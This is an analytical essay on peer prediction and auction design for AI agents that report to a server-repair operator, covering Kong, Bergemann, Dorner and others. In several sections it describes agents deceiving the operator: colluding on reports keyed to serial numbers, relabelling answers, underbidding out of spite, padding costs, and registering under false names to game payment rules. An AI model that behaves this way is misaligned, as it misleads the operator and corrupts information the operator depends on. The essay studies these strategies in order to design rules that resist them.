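Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), and later Shnayder and others (2016), avoided the need for predictions by giving each agent many similar tasks. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, give a simple form of the rule. The operator measures how often A and B agree about the same server, and subtracts how often A's report on one server matches B's report on a different one. If aᵢ and bᵢ are their reports on server i, and there are N servers, each agent receives

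(1/N) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = bᵢ] − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ 1[aᵢ = bⱼ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose half of the servers are faulty, and each agent sees the true state with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Two honest agents agree on the same server when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Their reports on different servers match half the time, so each agent earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If both always report "fault", their reports match on the same server and on different servers, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0.

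Honesty is also A's best response to an honest B. If A always reports "fault", it matches half of B's reports on the same server and half of those on other servers, so it earns nothing. If A reports the opposite of every observation, it earns 0.32 − 0.5 = −0.18.

The subtraction matters more when faults are rare. Suppose only one server in ten is faulty and the agents are as accurate as before. An honest B then reports "no fault" 74% of the time. A would match B 74% of the time by always reporting "no fault", but only 68% of the time by inspecting and reporting honestly, so A would earn more from the constant report if the operator paid for agreement alone. With the subtraction, A earns 0.74 − 0.74 = 0 by always reporting "no fault" and about 0.06 by reporting honestly.

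### Shared information that has nothing to do with the fault

Now suppose A and B both see the same coin toss for each server and report "fault" whenever it lands heads. They always agree about the same server, and their reports on different servers match half the time. The operator learns nothing about the servers from these reports, but each agent earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, almost three times what it would earn by reporting honestly.

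A and B could both report "fault" for every server with an odd serial number, which requires no real coin and no contact during the work. Once B does this, A has no reason to return to honesty. Its honest reports would match B's half the time, whether the two reports were about the same server or different ones, so they would earn nothing. Reporting by serial number is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays more than honest reporting does.

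The subtraction removes agreement that comes from giving the same answer everywhere. Serial numbers vary from server to server, as real faults do, so the rule cannot distinguish agreement based on serial numbers from agreement based on faults. It rewards information that the agents have in common, whether or not that information comes from the true state of the server.

This does not contradict the proofs that honest reporting earns the most. Roughly, these rules pay A according to how much its reports reveal about B's. The proofs rest on a mathematical fact stated in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018). If A distorts its observations in a way that is independent of B's report, given what A saw, the distortion cannot increase what A's reports reveal about B's. The serial number influences both reports, so this condition fails.

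Agents can also come to behave this way without any agreement. Kong and Schoenebeck asked which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so an expert whose pay depends on agreement may say Florida too. In their second example, students grade one another's essays and can either put effort into judging quality or quickly check the grammar. Two students are more likely to agree about the grammar. Kong and Schoenebeck credit Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown with showing that such low-effort signals can defeat the earlier peer-prediction rules.

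Their model of essay grading has figures from which the payments follow. Half of the essays are good, half are well written and half are long. Quality and writing go together in 80% of essays, while length has nothing to do with either. A grader who looks for quality perceives it correctly 70% of the time. For writing the figure is 90%, and for length 100%. If both graders report on the same feature, the rule above pays:

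| Feature both graders report | Agreement on the same essay | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 0.08 |
| Writing | 82% | 0.32 |
| Length | 100% | 0.50 |

Honest grading is not an equilibrium here. If one grader honestly reports quality, the other earns about 0.096 by reporting on the writing and only 0.08 by reporting on quality, because the writing better predicts what the first grader will say. The buyer gets less accurate grades as a result. The majority verdict of ten graders, with ties broken at random, would be correct for about 90% of essays if they judged quality but about 80% if they judged the writing. They would nearly always identify good writing, but writing matches quality in 80% of cases.

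On the repair platform, a server's own warning light could have the same effect as grammar. Both agents can read it quickly and see the same light, so they would agree more often by reporting what it shows than by inspecting the disks.

Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying more for information that is harder to get. They assume that an agent that makes the effort also knows what a less careful agent would say. An inspecting agent could then report the state of both the disk and the light, and the operator would pay for what the inspection adds. The operator has to know which kinds of information are more valuable, or assign enough tasks to infer this from the agents' reports.

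### Relabelled answers and what "informed truthful" guarantees

If A and B both reverse every report, they still agree on 68% of servers and earn 0.18, the same as if they were honest. Their reports contain the same information as honest ones, but an operator that takes them literally will replace the healthy disks and leave the failing ones. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, note that the operator could undo this relabelling only if it knew how each agent relabels its reports. They also cite a proof that no peer-prediction rule can exclude relabelling without prior information about how answers are distributed. The operator could detect the reversal by comparing the agents' reports with the true condition of a few servers it already knows.

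Relabelling does not increase the agents' payments under the rule, so they have little reason to coordinate on it unless they profit from the operator's mistakes, as an agent that sells replacement disks might.

Shnayder and others called their own rule informed truthful, meaning that no pair of strategies scores higher than honesty, and that a pair can match honesty only if both agents' reports depend on what they observed. Two agents that always report "fault" therefore score strictly lower than honest ones, though two that relabel their answers can score the same.

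With more than two possible answers, other departures from honesty can also go unpunished. The rule of Shnayder and others pays for pairs of answers that occur together more often than chance would produce. Suppose the answers are "healthy", "failing" and "failed", and that agents who see either "failing" or "failed" are more likely than chance to have a peer who saw "failing", and also more likely to have one who saw "failed". An agent that sees "failed" can then report "failing" without lowering its payment. Its reports still depend on what it saw, so the guarantee holds, but the operator no longer learns which disks have stopped working.

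The guarantee assumes that each agent chooses its report using only its own observation and perhaps some private randomness. Agents that base their reports on serial numbers violate this assumption, so an informed truthful rule can still pay them more for coordinating on meaningless reports than for reporting honestly. Agents from a single developer could coordinate particularly easily.

### Confidence, and sales between parties that do not trust each other

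Kong and colleagues also describe a rule for reports of confidence. Let a(y) and b(y) be the probabilities that A and B assign to state y, and let p(y) be how common that state is in general, which the operator has to know. Define

K = Σ a(y)b(y) / p(y)

summing over the possible states. The payment is the average of 2(K − 1) when both forecasts concern the same server, minus the average of K² − 1 when they concern different servers. K is large when both agents assign a high probability to the same state, especially a rare one.

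The agents in the earlier example see the true state 80% of the time. An honest agent that sees a fault reports an 80% chance of one, and two such agents earn about 0.13 each. If A raises its stated confidence to 95% while B stays honest, both averages rise, but the second rises more, so A's payment falls to about 0.10. The operator can therefore discourage exaggeration without finding out whether either forecast was right. C's claim that it has a 95% chance of completing a repair is harder to test this way, because another agent would have to make its own forecast of C's success.

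Their work is aimed mainly at the sale of information that nobody can verify. In their example, a medical company wants several hospitals to label images as benign or malignant. The company doesn't want to pay before it knows the labels are worth something, but a hospital that shows its labels first has nothing left to sell. A trusted intermediary could solve this, but it would see every label and might become a monopolist.

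The Smart Info-Dealer (SMind) protocol replaces the intermediary with three tools. Peer prediction sets the price by comparing the hospitals' labels. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, lets the hospitals compute this price jointly without showing each other their labels. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, holds the money, and the company gets the labels only if the trade goes through. Competing developers could use the same method to sell their agents' inspection reports to the operator without showing them to one another.

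Such secrecy stops one seller from copying another's answers, but two sellers can still agree on a code beforehand. Kong and colleagues assume that each seller receives the questions in its own random order. This prevents codes based on position, such as labelling every second image malignant, but not codes based on something visible in the image, such as a patient number.

### Peer discipline when agents have different beliefs about one another

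Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply peer prediction to more than observations. They want each agent to report its whole type, which includes its preferences, its abilities and its beliefs, and then to take the action that the designer recommends. Each type has its own belief about which types the other agents are. Write β(t̂ᵢ) for the belief that goes with the type agent i reports, and t̂₋ᵢ for what the others report. The agent's reward is

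rᵢ = Λ[2β(t̂ᵢ)(t̂₋ᵢ) − ‖β(t̂ᵢ)‖²] − uᵢ(t̂ᵢ)

The part in brackets is the quadratic rule, a proper scoring rule. It equals twice the probability that the reported type assigns to the others' actual reports, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities that type assigns. Λ sets the size of the reward. The last term subtracts what the reported type would gain from the outcome, so an honest agent no longer cares which outcome the designer chooses. An agent that disobeys the recommendation, or reports a type that the designer considers impossible, receives a reward of minus infinity.

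Their theorem requires that any two types of the same agent hold different beliefs about the other agents. If this condition holds and Λ is large enough, honesty and obedience are an equilibrium for any plan the agents can carry out.

A server repair can illustrate their two-type example. Two agents examine a server that is faulty half the time. If it is faulty, both see a fault and are type H. If it is healthy, one of them at random sees a false alarm and is type H, while the other sees nothing and is type L. The operator wants the agents to replace the server's disk only if the server is faulty, but each agent always prefers to replace the disk.

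An agent of type H believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other is also H. An agent of type L is certain that the other is H. Before multiplication by Λ, the scores are:

| Agent's report | If the other reports H | If the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, type H expects a payoff of 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. Type L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Lying lowers either type's expected payoff by 2/9, so both report honestly. The operator has the disk replaced only when both report H, and this decision is always right.

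The same scores also support an equilibrium in which neither agent's report depends on what it saw. If A always reports L and B always reports H, A scores 1 every time and B scores 1/9. Neither can gain by changing its report, because A would drop to 7/9 and B to −1. A also scores more than the 2/3 it would average if both were honest. The operator never replaces the disk and is wrong half the time. Bergemann and colleagues leave the question of how to rule out unwanted equilibria to future work.

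### The debt to Crémer and McLean

Bergemann and colleagues present their result as a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean's work from the 1980s. Crémer and McLean showed that when bidders' private information is correlated, a seller can add a bet on the other bidders' reports that breaks even for an honest bidder and loses money for a dishonest one.

For example, A's repair cost is either $40 or $60, and B's is either low or high. If A's cost is $40, B's is low with probability two thirds. If A's cost is $60, B's is low with probability one third. The operator pays A $40 if it reports $40. If A reports $60, the operator pays it $18 when B reports a low cost and $81 when B reports a high one. If A's cost is $60, it receives (1/3) × $18 + (2/3) × $81 = $60 on average from reporting $60, which exactly covers its cost. If A's cost is $40, it would receive only $39 on average from reporting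 $60, so it reports honestly and receives $40.

The operator therefore pays A no more than its cost on average, whereas under the second-price rule A kept a profit of $15. However, A will sometimes receive only $18 for a $60 repair. A small repair firm might refuse these terms, but the theory assumes that participants care only about their average earnings and can afford the losses.

The bets must grow as the types' beliefs become more alike. If the chance that B's cost is low were 51% when A's cost is $40 and 49% when A's cost is $60, the operator would need a bet in which A loses about $510 or wins about $490 to remove the same $20 temptation.

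In the result of Bergemann and colleagues, Λ is large enough if it is at least M/δ. M is the largest difference between what the true type and the reported type would gain from the same outcome. δ measures how far apart the types' beliefs are, and equals the smallest sum of squared differences between the probabilities of any two types of the same agent. In the two-type example δ is 2/9, so if M were $10, a Λ of $45 would be enough. If the two types instead put the chance that the other agent is H at 66% and 67%, δ would be 0.0002 and this formula would give a Λ of $50,000. The reward for reporting the second type would then differ by $34,000 depending on the other agent's report. The operator could reduce this difference by subtracting an amount that depends only on the other agent's report, but the differences in rewards would still grow without limit as the beliefs converged.

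Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards are free and unbounded. This is plausible for a developer that sets its own model's rewards in training, but the operator of the repair platform pays in money, cannot impose an infinite fine, and may be unable to influence a rival company's agent through payments at all.

Their designer also needs a complete list of the possible types and, for each type, its beliefs about the other agents and the value it places on every outcome. The agents do not have to share a common view of the world, but the main thing the designer can leave unknown is which of the listed types it is facing. An operator that cannot inspect any of the three agents has no obvious way to draw up such a list.

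### Learning the beliefs over time

Han and colleagues addressed part of this problem in December 2025. Their operator starts without knowing what each agent's observation implies about the others', and estimates this from past reports. But the estimates are reliable only if those reports were honest, and agents report honestly only if their payments are based on reasonably good estimates.

DRAM begins with a warm-start phase in which the operator obtains the true answer to each task from an outside expert and pays agents for being correct. The operator then stops buying answers and pays each agent for agreeing with another. It estimates the agents' beliefs and adds a safety margin, setting payments that would keep agents honest under any beliefs close to the estimate. As reports accumulate, the estimate improves and the operator reduces the margin.

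One of their examples, converted to dollars, shows why the margin is necessary. Two agents sort images into two equally common kinds. Each is right 90% of the time, and looking at an image costs an agent $10. The cheapest rule that keeps them honest pays each agent about $15.63 when their labels agree and charges it the same amount when they differ. They agree 82% of the time, so each receives $10 on average. If their real accuracy is only 80%, they agree 68% of the time and each receives about $5.63, which is less than the cost of looking, so they would do better to guess. Raising both the payment and the charge to $100 keeps them honest at either level of accuracy, but costs the operator an average of $64 per label if they are 90% accurate.

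The payments also depend on how informative the agents are about each other. If two such agents agreed only 51% of the time, even the cheapest rule would require payments and charges of $500. This is the same problem as with δ, and learning does not remove it.

Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every agent has a reason to be honest in every round. The total paid beyond the minimum grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the excess per task shrinks as tasks are added. They also prove that no learning rule that keeps agents honest can do substantially better in the worst case. In simulations with three agents and a million tasks, the warm start took about 100,000 tasks. The simulated agents were honest by design, but Han and colleagues calculated whether an agent could have gained by lying or by not looking, and found no such case in 1,000 runs.

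The proof assumes that agents care only about the current payment. A developer that expects its agent to work on the platform for years could have it misreport early on, so that the operator learns the wrong beliefs and pays more later. Han and colleagues argue that lies in a small share of rounds would bias the estimates too little to exceed the safety margin. That argument does not cover agents that change their behaviour together after the warm start. If two agents in the image example began to label by file number, they would agree every time and collect $15.63 per image without looking at any of the images. The operator would then count their code as genuine agreement in its next estimate.

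## Theory: what changes when the reporting agents belong to rivals

The second-price rule makes honesty a dominant strategy for an agent that cares only about its own profit. In the repair example, honest reports of $40, $55 and $70 give A the job and a $15 profit. But B, whose cost is $55, can report $41. A still wins but receives $41 and earns $1, so B has reduced a competitor's profit by $14 at no expense to itself.

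Suppose B's developer gains α dollars for every dollar that A loses, perhaps because A's developer would have spent the money on winning over B's customers. Reporting $41 is then worth $14α to B's developer, which is positive however small α is, so honesty is no longer B's dominant strategy.

### Bidding to hurt a rival

Economists call this spiteful bidding, even when the motive is commercial. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, model bidders who lose α times whatever profit a winning rival makes. In the sales they study, a spiteful bidder offers more than the object is worth to it, which in a repair auction corresponds to reporting less than its cost. In their example, α is 1, the bidder faces one honest rival, and values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The bidder then does best to bid halfway between its own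 value and 1. It sometimes wins at a loss, but it loses less this way than it gains by making its rival pay more.

B faces the same trade-off because it doesn't know A's cost. If A's cost were $50, a report of $41 would win B the job at $50, and B would lose $5 on the repair. Suppose that only A and B compete, that A reports honestly, and that A's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. B's best report is then its own cost divided by 1 + α, which is $50 if α is 0.1 and $27.50 if α is 1. A weak interest in A's losses therefore distorts B's report only slightly.

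Spite lowers what the operator pays. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham) shows that a second-price auction earns the seller more than a first-price auction when bidders have even the slightest interest in reducing others' profits, as long as they still care about their own. But the operator loses accurate information about costs and may hire the wrong agent. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) shows that equilibria can be inefficient when bidders are spiteful to different degrees. For example, if α is 0.5 for B and zero for A, B reports about $37 and wins a job that A would have done for $15 less.

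An auction with a falling price does not solve the problem. Morgan and colleagues find that bidders in the equivalent ascending auction bid above their values once only two remain. On the repair platform, B could stay in after the price fell below $55, and each further dollar the price dropped would come out of A's profit until A or B left.

When rivals know each other's costs, A can retaliate. If B reports $41 and A reports $42, B wins, receives $42 and loses $13, while A gives up only its remaining $1 of profit. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* (Nishimura et al., 2011) predicts this pattern, in which weaker bidders overbid and stronger ones underbid in response, and its laboratory results broadly fit the prediction.

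Telecommunications companies seem to bid this way in spectrum auctions, since they go on competing afterwards. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 2020 5G auction, in which Cellcom paid 30% more than Pelephone for an inferior package. Cellcom's chief executive wrote, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". A court rejected Cellcom's challenge to the auction design. We cannot tell from prices alone what the other bidders intended, because a company that badly wanted the spectrum might have bid just as aggressively.

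### Rules that protect agents from their rivals

Aradhye and colleagues ask which rules would keep agents honest if each put its own profit first but hurt rivals whenever it could do so without reducing its own profit. They require that honest agents never lose by taking part, and that honesty remain best even for an agent that knows the other reports. Only sequences of fixed offers satisfy these conditions. The operator sets the order of the agents and a price for each in advance, then offers the job to each in turn until one accepts. An agent cannot reduce a rival's payment by misreporting, because no price depends on a report.

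Fixed offers often fail to hire the cheapest agent. Suppose a working server is worth $100 to the operator, and each agent's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Adapting a formula that Aradhye and colleagues derive for sales gives offers of about $30 to the first agent, $37.50 to the second and $50 to the third. If the order is A, B, C, all three refuse and the server stays broken. If A comes last, it accepts $50. On average the operator gains about $48 per server, compared with $53 under an honest second-price auction with a $50 ceiling.

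They also prove that a rule meeting their conditions can treat all agents alike, or guarantee that the winner has the best report, only if it never assigns the job. The result on equal treatment applies to rules that don't use chance. An operator could draw the order by lot, and whichever order came up, no agent could hurt another without loss to itself.

Even fixed offers fail if rivalry is strong enough. Suppose the operator offers B $50 and, if B refuses, offers A $50. If B accepts, it loses $5 on the repair but deprives A of a $10 profit, which is worthwhile to B if α exceeds 0.5. Aradhye and colleagues reply that shareholders are rarely willing to take a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor. But Brandt and colleagues are writing about closed markets, where a competitor's loss is likely to bring future gains, so shareholders might well accept a loss.

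*An Externality-Robust Auction* (Bartling and Netzer, 2014) protects agents differently. The winner receives exactly its reported cost, so an honest winner makes no profit on the job itself. Every agent, winner or loser, also receives a bonus that depends only on its own report and equals the profit it could have expected under the second-price rule. The bonus shrinks as the reported cost rises, just fast enough to make overstating costs unprofitable. With costs distributed as before, but without the ceiling, the bonuses are $7.20 for A, $3.04 for B and $0.90 for C. If B reports $41, A still gets $40 for the job and its $7.20 bonus.

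On average the operator pays the same as under the second-price rule. But it must know how costs are distributed to set the bonuses, and reporting honestly is now an agent's best choice only if the other agents are honest too.

Bartling and Netzer tested both auctions on people who bid in pairs over 24 rounds. In the second-price auction, bids averaged about 10% above the bidders' values. In the new auction, the average difference between bids and values was indistinguishable from zero. When the opponent in the second-price auction was a computer, which had no earnings to reduce, overbidding fell to about 4%. Concern with the opponent's earnings can explain this drop, but not the overbidding that remained.

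### Harm from who wins and harm from who profits

A rival's success can also harm B for reasons unrelated to the price. Suppose whoever repairs the server sees the customer's logs, and A's developer would use them to take $20 of business from B's developer, but C's developer would not. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti) studies sales like this, in which a buyer who misses out suffers a loss that depends on who gets the object. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) notes that such effects arise naturally when bidders keep dealing with one another after the auction.

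If the operator asks only for costs, B has no good answer, because its best report depends on which rival would otherwise win. B would benefit from reporting as little as $35 to keep the job from A, but from reporting $55 if its only rival were C. In *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1999), a bidder's private information therefore includes its payoff for every possible winner.

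VCG can handle this harm if agents may report it. If A does the job, the total cost is A's $40 plus B's $20 loss, or $60. If B does it, the total is B's own cost of $55, so the operator chooses B. Without B, the job would have cost the others $40, so the operator pays B $40. B loses $15 on the repair but avoids the $20 loss, and reporting honestly is its best choice.

So VCG would keep the cheapest agent out of a job to protect a competitor. If A's developer would have won the $20 of business by offering customers something better, B's loss is matched by a gain to customers, who report nothing to the operator. An operator that accepts such claims should at least consider who else is affected and has not reported.

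Agents also cannot escape this kind of harm by leaving. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows that some agents do best to stay out of the market even though the harm still reaches them. The auction in *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* adjusts each loser's payment by exactly the harm it suffers from the winner, so the harm no longer affects bids. On the repair platform, B would receive $20 whenever A won. The operator would need to know the harm independently, since B would exaggerate any loss that was fully compensated.

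VCG cannot account for B's wish that A earn less money, because its formula assumes that each agent's value uᵢ(x, θᵢ) depends on the outcome x, such as who gets the job, and not on what other agents receive. A's transfer is reduced by W₋A, the best total that the other agents could have reached without A. If B were self-interested, it would report honestly because it cannot influence W₋B, the corresponding term in its own transfer. But B's report does help determine W₋A. By reporting $41 instead of $55, B raises W₋A from −$55 to −$41 and lowers A's transfer by $14. Asking B to report its α as well would not help, because B would still care about a payment that its own report changes.

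The same rivalry can produce both kinds of harm. The outcome itself causes harm if A's developer gains data or customers from doing the job. If the developer uses its profit to cut prices elsewhere, the harm comes from the money, and an operator would need something like Bartling and Netzer's rule to remove it.

### Competitors that pool model updates

Rivals may also want to share what they have learned. In federated learning, each firm trains a model on its own data and sends a server only an update, a set of suggested changes to a shared model. The server averages the updates but cannot check them against the firms' data, which it never sees. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that want a good model for themselves and bad ones for their competitors.

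Their simplest case is a single average. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, pool their estimates of how many weeks a type of disk lasts, and all three have correctly measured 100. A and C report 100, but B reports 130, which raises the pooled average to 110. B knows its lie added 10, so it subtracts 10 and recovers the right answer, while A and C are left with 110.

Dorner and colleagues define firm i's payoff as

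Rᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖θⱼ − μ‖² − λᵢ‖θᵢ − μ‖²

where N is the number of firms, θⱼ is firm j's final estimate, μ is the true value, and λᵢ measures how much firm i cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors. A firm can defend itself by relying more on its own data. But as long as it gives the pooled average any weight, its rivals gain by distorting their reports further. Dorner and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which every distortion is finite, so pooling becomes useless.

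Their remedy borrows from peer prediction. Each firm pays a constant times the squared distance between its report and the average, and the other firms split that payment equally. In the disk example, B is 20 weeks from the average, and A and C are each 10 weeks from it. If the constant is 1/2, B pays 200 and receives 50, so it loses 150. B gains only 100 from its rivals' errors, so it does better to report honestly.

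With N firms, honesty is an equilibrium if C exceeds 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/3 for three firms and 1/80 for ten. Honest firms' payments cancel out on average, so the scheme needs no outside money. A firm does better by joining than by working alone if its λᵢ is greater than 0.75 when there are three firms, while 0.12 is enough when there are ten.

A second scheme uses no money. The server adds random error to the average it sends back to each firm, with more error the further that firm's report was from the average. The original proof overlooked firms that ignore the server's answer and can therefore distort their reports without limit. Dorner and colleagues found the gap while trying to have a language model translate the results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The corrected theorem requires every firm to give the server's answer at least some weight.

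Both schemes also make assumptions about the firms' data and motives. The payment scheme assumes that the amount of money each developer thinks its rivals' errors are worth is known. If B's developer valued its rivals' errors twice as highly, C would have to be twice as large. The firms' data can differ only by chance, so no firm expects to be further from the average than the others. If B serviced mostly old disks and honestly reported 70 weeks each time, it would have to keep paying because its reports were far from the average.

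Dishonest equilibria also exist. Dorner and colleagues argue that firms would struggle to coordinate on them and would earn less in total. But they also cite an experiment by Gao and others in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though an honest equilibrium was available, so the argument is not conclusive.

For full model training, they prove that large enough payments keep the noise that firms add as small as desired. The proof applies to a class of well-behaved training problems with a single best solution, when firms add random noise of a size fixed in advance. It does not cover a firm that pushes the shared model in a chosen direction.

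Dorner and colleagues then simulated training on two harder problems, recognising handwritten characters and judging the sentiment of Twitter posts. One third of the writers added noise to their updates and the rest were honest. Adding noise benefited the writers who did it when there were no penalties, but once penalties were large enough, they did best by adding almost none. In the handwriting test, heavy noise raised the shared model's error score by 0.042. When the penalty was set to four times a level that already deterred such noise, nine in ten honest writers still paid less than 0.006 on average. The researchers varied the noise themselves and calculated which level would have been best for the writers adding it, so the simulated writers made no choices.

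### What the developer trains the agent to want

The operator of the repair platform pays B's developer, but B writes the reports. A payment rule can therefore make B honest only if it gives the developer a reason to want an honest agent and the developer then succeeds in producing one.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, represent such situations as two games with the same moves. The agent game's payoffs are what the agents pursue, and the principal game's payoffs are what their principals receive. In a control failure, an agent doesn't act in line with its principal's preferences. In a cooperation failure, agents fail to work well together, even if each does what its principal wants. Either can result from conflicting goals or from a lack of skill. If B underbids by mistake and loses its developer money, that is a control failure. If B reports $41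 because its developer wants to hurt A, the developer has full control of B and the failure is one of cooperation.

The second-price and VCG proofs still apply in the principal game if each developer has one agent and cares only about its own profit. In training, a developer in effect chooses a report for every cost its agent might have. Honesty is best for each cost, so an honest agent is the best choice whatever agents the rivals deploy. The proofs carry over to the agent game only if training succeeds. If a developer uses one model on many platforms, an agent that has learned to pad its costs where winners are paid what they ask for may also pad them under a second-price rule.

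Results that depend on very large rewards, such as the theorem of Bergemann and colleagues, are harder to apply because no single party on the repair platform controls every agent's reward. B's developer can set any reward in training, but it needs a reason to choose one that benefits the operator. The operator has that reason, but it can penalize a developer only up to the amount the developer has deposited or can be made to pay.

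The theorem is still useful where moderate payments are enough. But when the types' beliefs are nearly identical, it requires huge losses, and a developer facing them could abandon its account. Crémer and McLean's bets on rivals' costs have the same weakness.

Rivalry creates a problem that raising Λ cannot solve. In the two-type example of Bergemann and colleagues, if B saw a fault, it expects to lose 2/9 of a point by reporting that it saw nothing. The lie also lowers A's score, from 7/9 to 1/9 if A saw a fault too, and from 1 to −1 if A saw nothing. B considers the first case twice as likely as the second, so it expects A to lose 10/9 points, five times its own loss. B therefore gains by lying if α exceeds 0.2. Raising Λ multiplies both losses by the same factor, so the threshold does not change.

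Other scoring rules do better. The rule that compares agreement on the same server with agreement on different servers pays both agents in a pair the same amount. In the earlier example, two honest agents earned 0.18 each. If B reports at random, both earn nothing, so B loses as much as A does and stays honest for any α below 1. If the operator also uses B's reports to score C, reporting at random reduces B's rivals' earnings by 0.36 in total and becomes worthwhile for B once α exceeds 0.5.

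Opposed interests can also help the operator. Bergemann and colleagues consider two agents that each choose an action and have opposite biases. Suppose agents A and B can both see that a repair needs a certain budget, but A's developer wants it 0.1 higher and B's developer wants it 0.1 lower. Each agent's payoff falls by the square of the difference between its proposal and the budget its developer wants. If the operator also penalises each agent by 4.5 times the squared difference between the two proposals, A proposes 0.01 too much and B proposes 0.01 too little.

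The operator can make these errors as small as it likes by increasing the charge. However, it must know how the two biases are related. If both developers wanted 0.1 more, the agents would agree on a budget 0.1 too high and pay nothing.

### Agent design as a game

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, model the choice of agents as a game. Each stakeholder selects a model, prompts, tools and training, and its payoff depends on what the others select. Sourbut and colleagues do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents.

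The repair platform shows how such a game can go wrong. Suppose A's and B's developers compete under the second-price rule for jobs on which each agent's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. Each developer can deploy an honest agent or one that always reports 10% less than its cost. Their average profits per job are:

| | B is honest | B reports 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A $16.67, B $16.67 | A $13.50, B $16.50 |
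| A reports 10% less | A $16.50, B $13.50 | A $13.33, B $13.33 |

Switching to the dishonest agent costs a developer 17 cents per job and its rival $3.17, whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore switch if α is above about 0.05, and each earns $3.33 less than if both had stayed honest. The operator then pays less and still hires the cheaper agent, so it has little reason to intervene unless it needs the true costs. If only one developer switches, the more expensive agent wins 5% of the jobs.

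Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two parties deploy bargaining agents. Each chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both use the cheap model, the second party adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. With the expensive models and no tool, the first would have earned 3.91 and the second 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, they still choose cheap models but earn 4.62 and 3.85, so the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party would have some reason to oppose the ban because it earns slightly less.

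Payments can also change which agents people deploy, sometimes at no cost. In another of their examples, two parties must choose the same message format but prefer different ones. A mediator promises a bonus to whichever party uses free-form language while the other doesn't. Free-form language then becomes each party's best choice whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator never pays the bonus.

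These remedies depend on seeing which design each party has chosen. A platform can ban a tool it supplies, but it cannot easily see whether B was trained to report 10% less than its cost.

### Several agents behind one developer

A developer that owns several agents can coordinate their reports. If A and B belong to the same developer, B can report $100 instead of $55. C's report then sets the price, A receives $70 instead of $55, and the developer's profit doubles to $30. Neither agent could have raised its own profit by lying. In an early version of their paper on nuclear weapons, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1994) find that the revenue-maximising equilibrium withstands coalitions if buyers cannot arrange side payments. A developer that owns both agents needs no side payments, because it already receives both agents' profits.

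A developer with only one agent can register it under several names. Suppose a service can't run until two servers are repaired. B offers to repair both for $90 but won't repair just one. A can repair either server for $50 or both for $100. If everyone reports honestly under VCG, B gets the work. But A can instead register as two agents, A1 and A2, that each offer to repair one server for $20, and their total of $40 beats B's $90.

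VCG pays A1 and A2 as if they were separate agents. Without A1, the operator would have had to give both repairs to B at $90. With A1, the only other reported cost is A2's $20, so A1 receives $90 − $20 = $70. A2 also receives $70. The developer collects $140 for work that cost it $100, and the operator pays $140 for repairs that B would have done at a cost of $90. Under a single name, A would have received only $90 and lost $10.

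Peer prediction can also reward a developer for entering agents under false names. Suppose the operator scores each agent against both of the others, using the agreement rule described above, and averages the two scores. If all three agents are honest, each averages 0.18. If two of them belong to one developer, those two can report "fault" for every server with an odd serial number. They then score 0.5 against each other and zero against the honest third agent, so each averages 0.25, while the honest agent's average falls to zero.

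The more independent agents there are, the less this strategy earns. With two honest outsiders, the pair's average is about 0.17, less than it would earn by being honest. But the developer can bring the average back up to 0.25 by registering a third name.

False names can completely defeat Dorner and colleagues' payments. In the disk example, suppose B's developer registers a second firm and both report 130 weeks, while A and C report 100. The average is 115, and all four reports are 15 weeks from it. Every firm pays and receives the same amount, so the lie costs B nothing. A and C still have an error of 15 weeks, whatever the value of the payment constant C. Bartling and Netzer's auction is also vulnerable, but because a developer collects a bonus for each additional name.

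An operator that knows who owns each agent can treat a developer's agents as a single participant in VCG, and can score each agent only against other developers' agents. The serial-number code would then earn nothing if the other developers were honest. Signed agent cards do not establish who owns each agent, because one company can hold many keys. Separate developers can also agree on a code among themselves, and checking ownership would not reveal it.

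### Agents that work for competing platforms

Platforms can also be rivals. *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents* (Han and Leal, 2024) considers principals who compete for the same agents and cannot see one another's offers. Suppose two repair platforms hire the same two agents. Each platform wants to know whether the other has changed its terms, and only the agents can tell it. Each therefore promises one pay schedule if both agents report a change, another if both report none, and nothing if they disagree.

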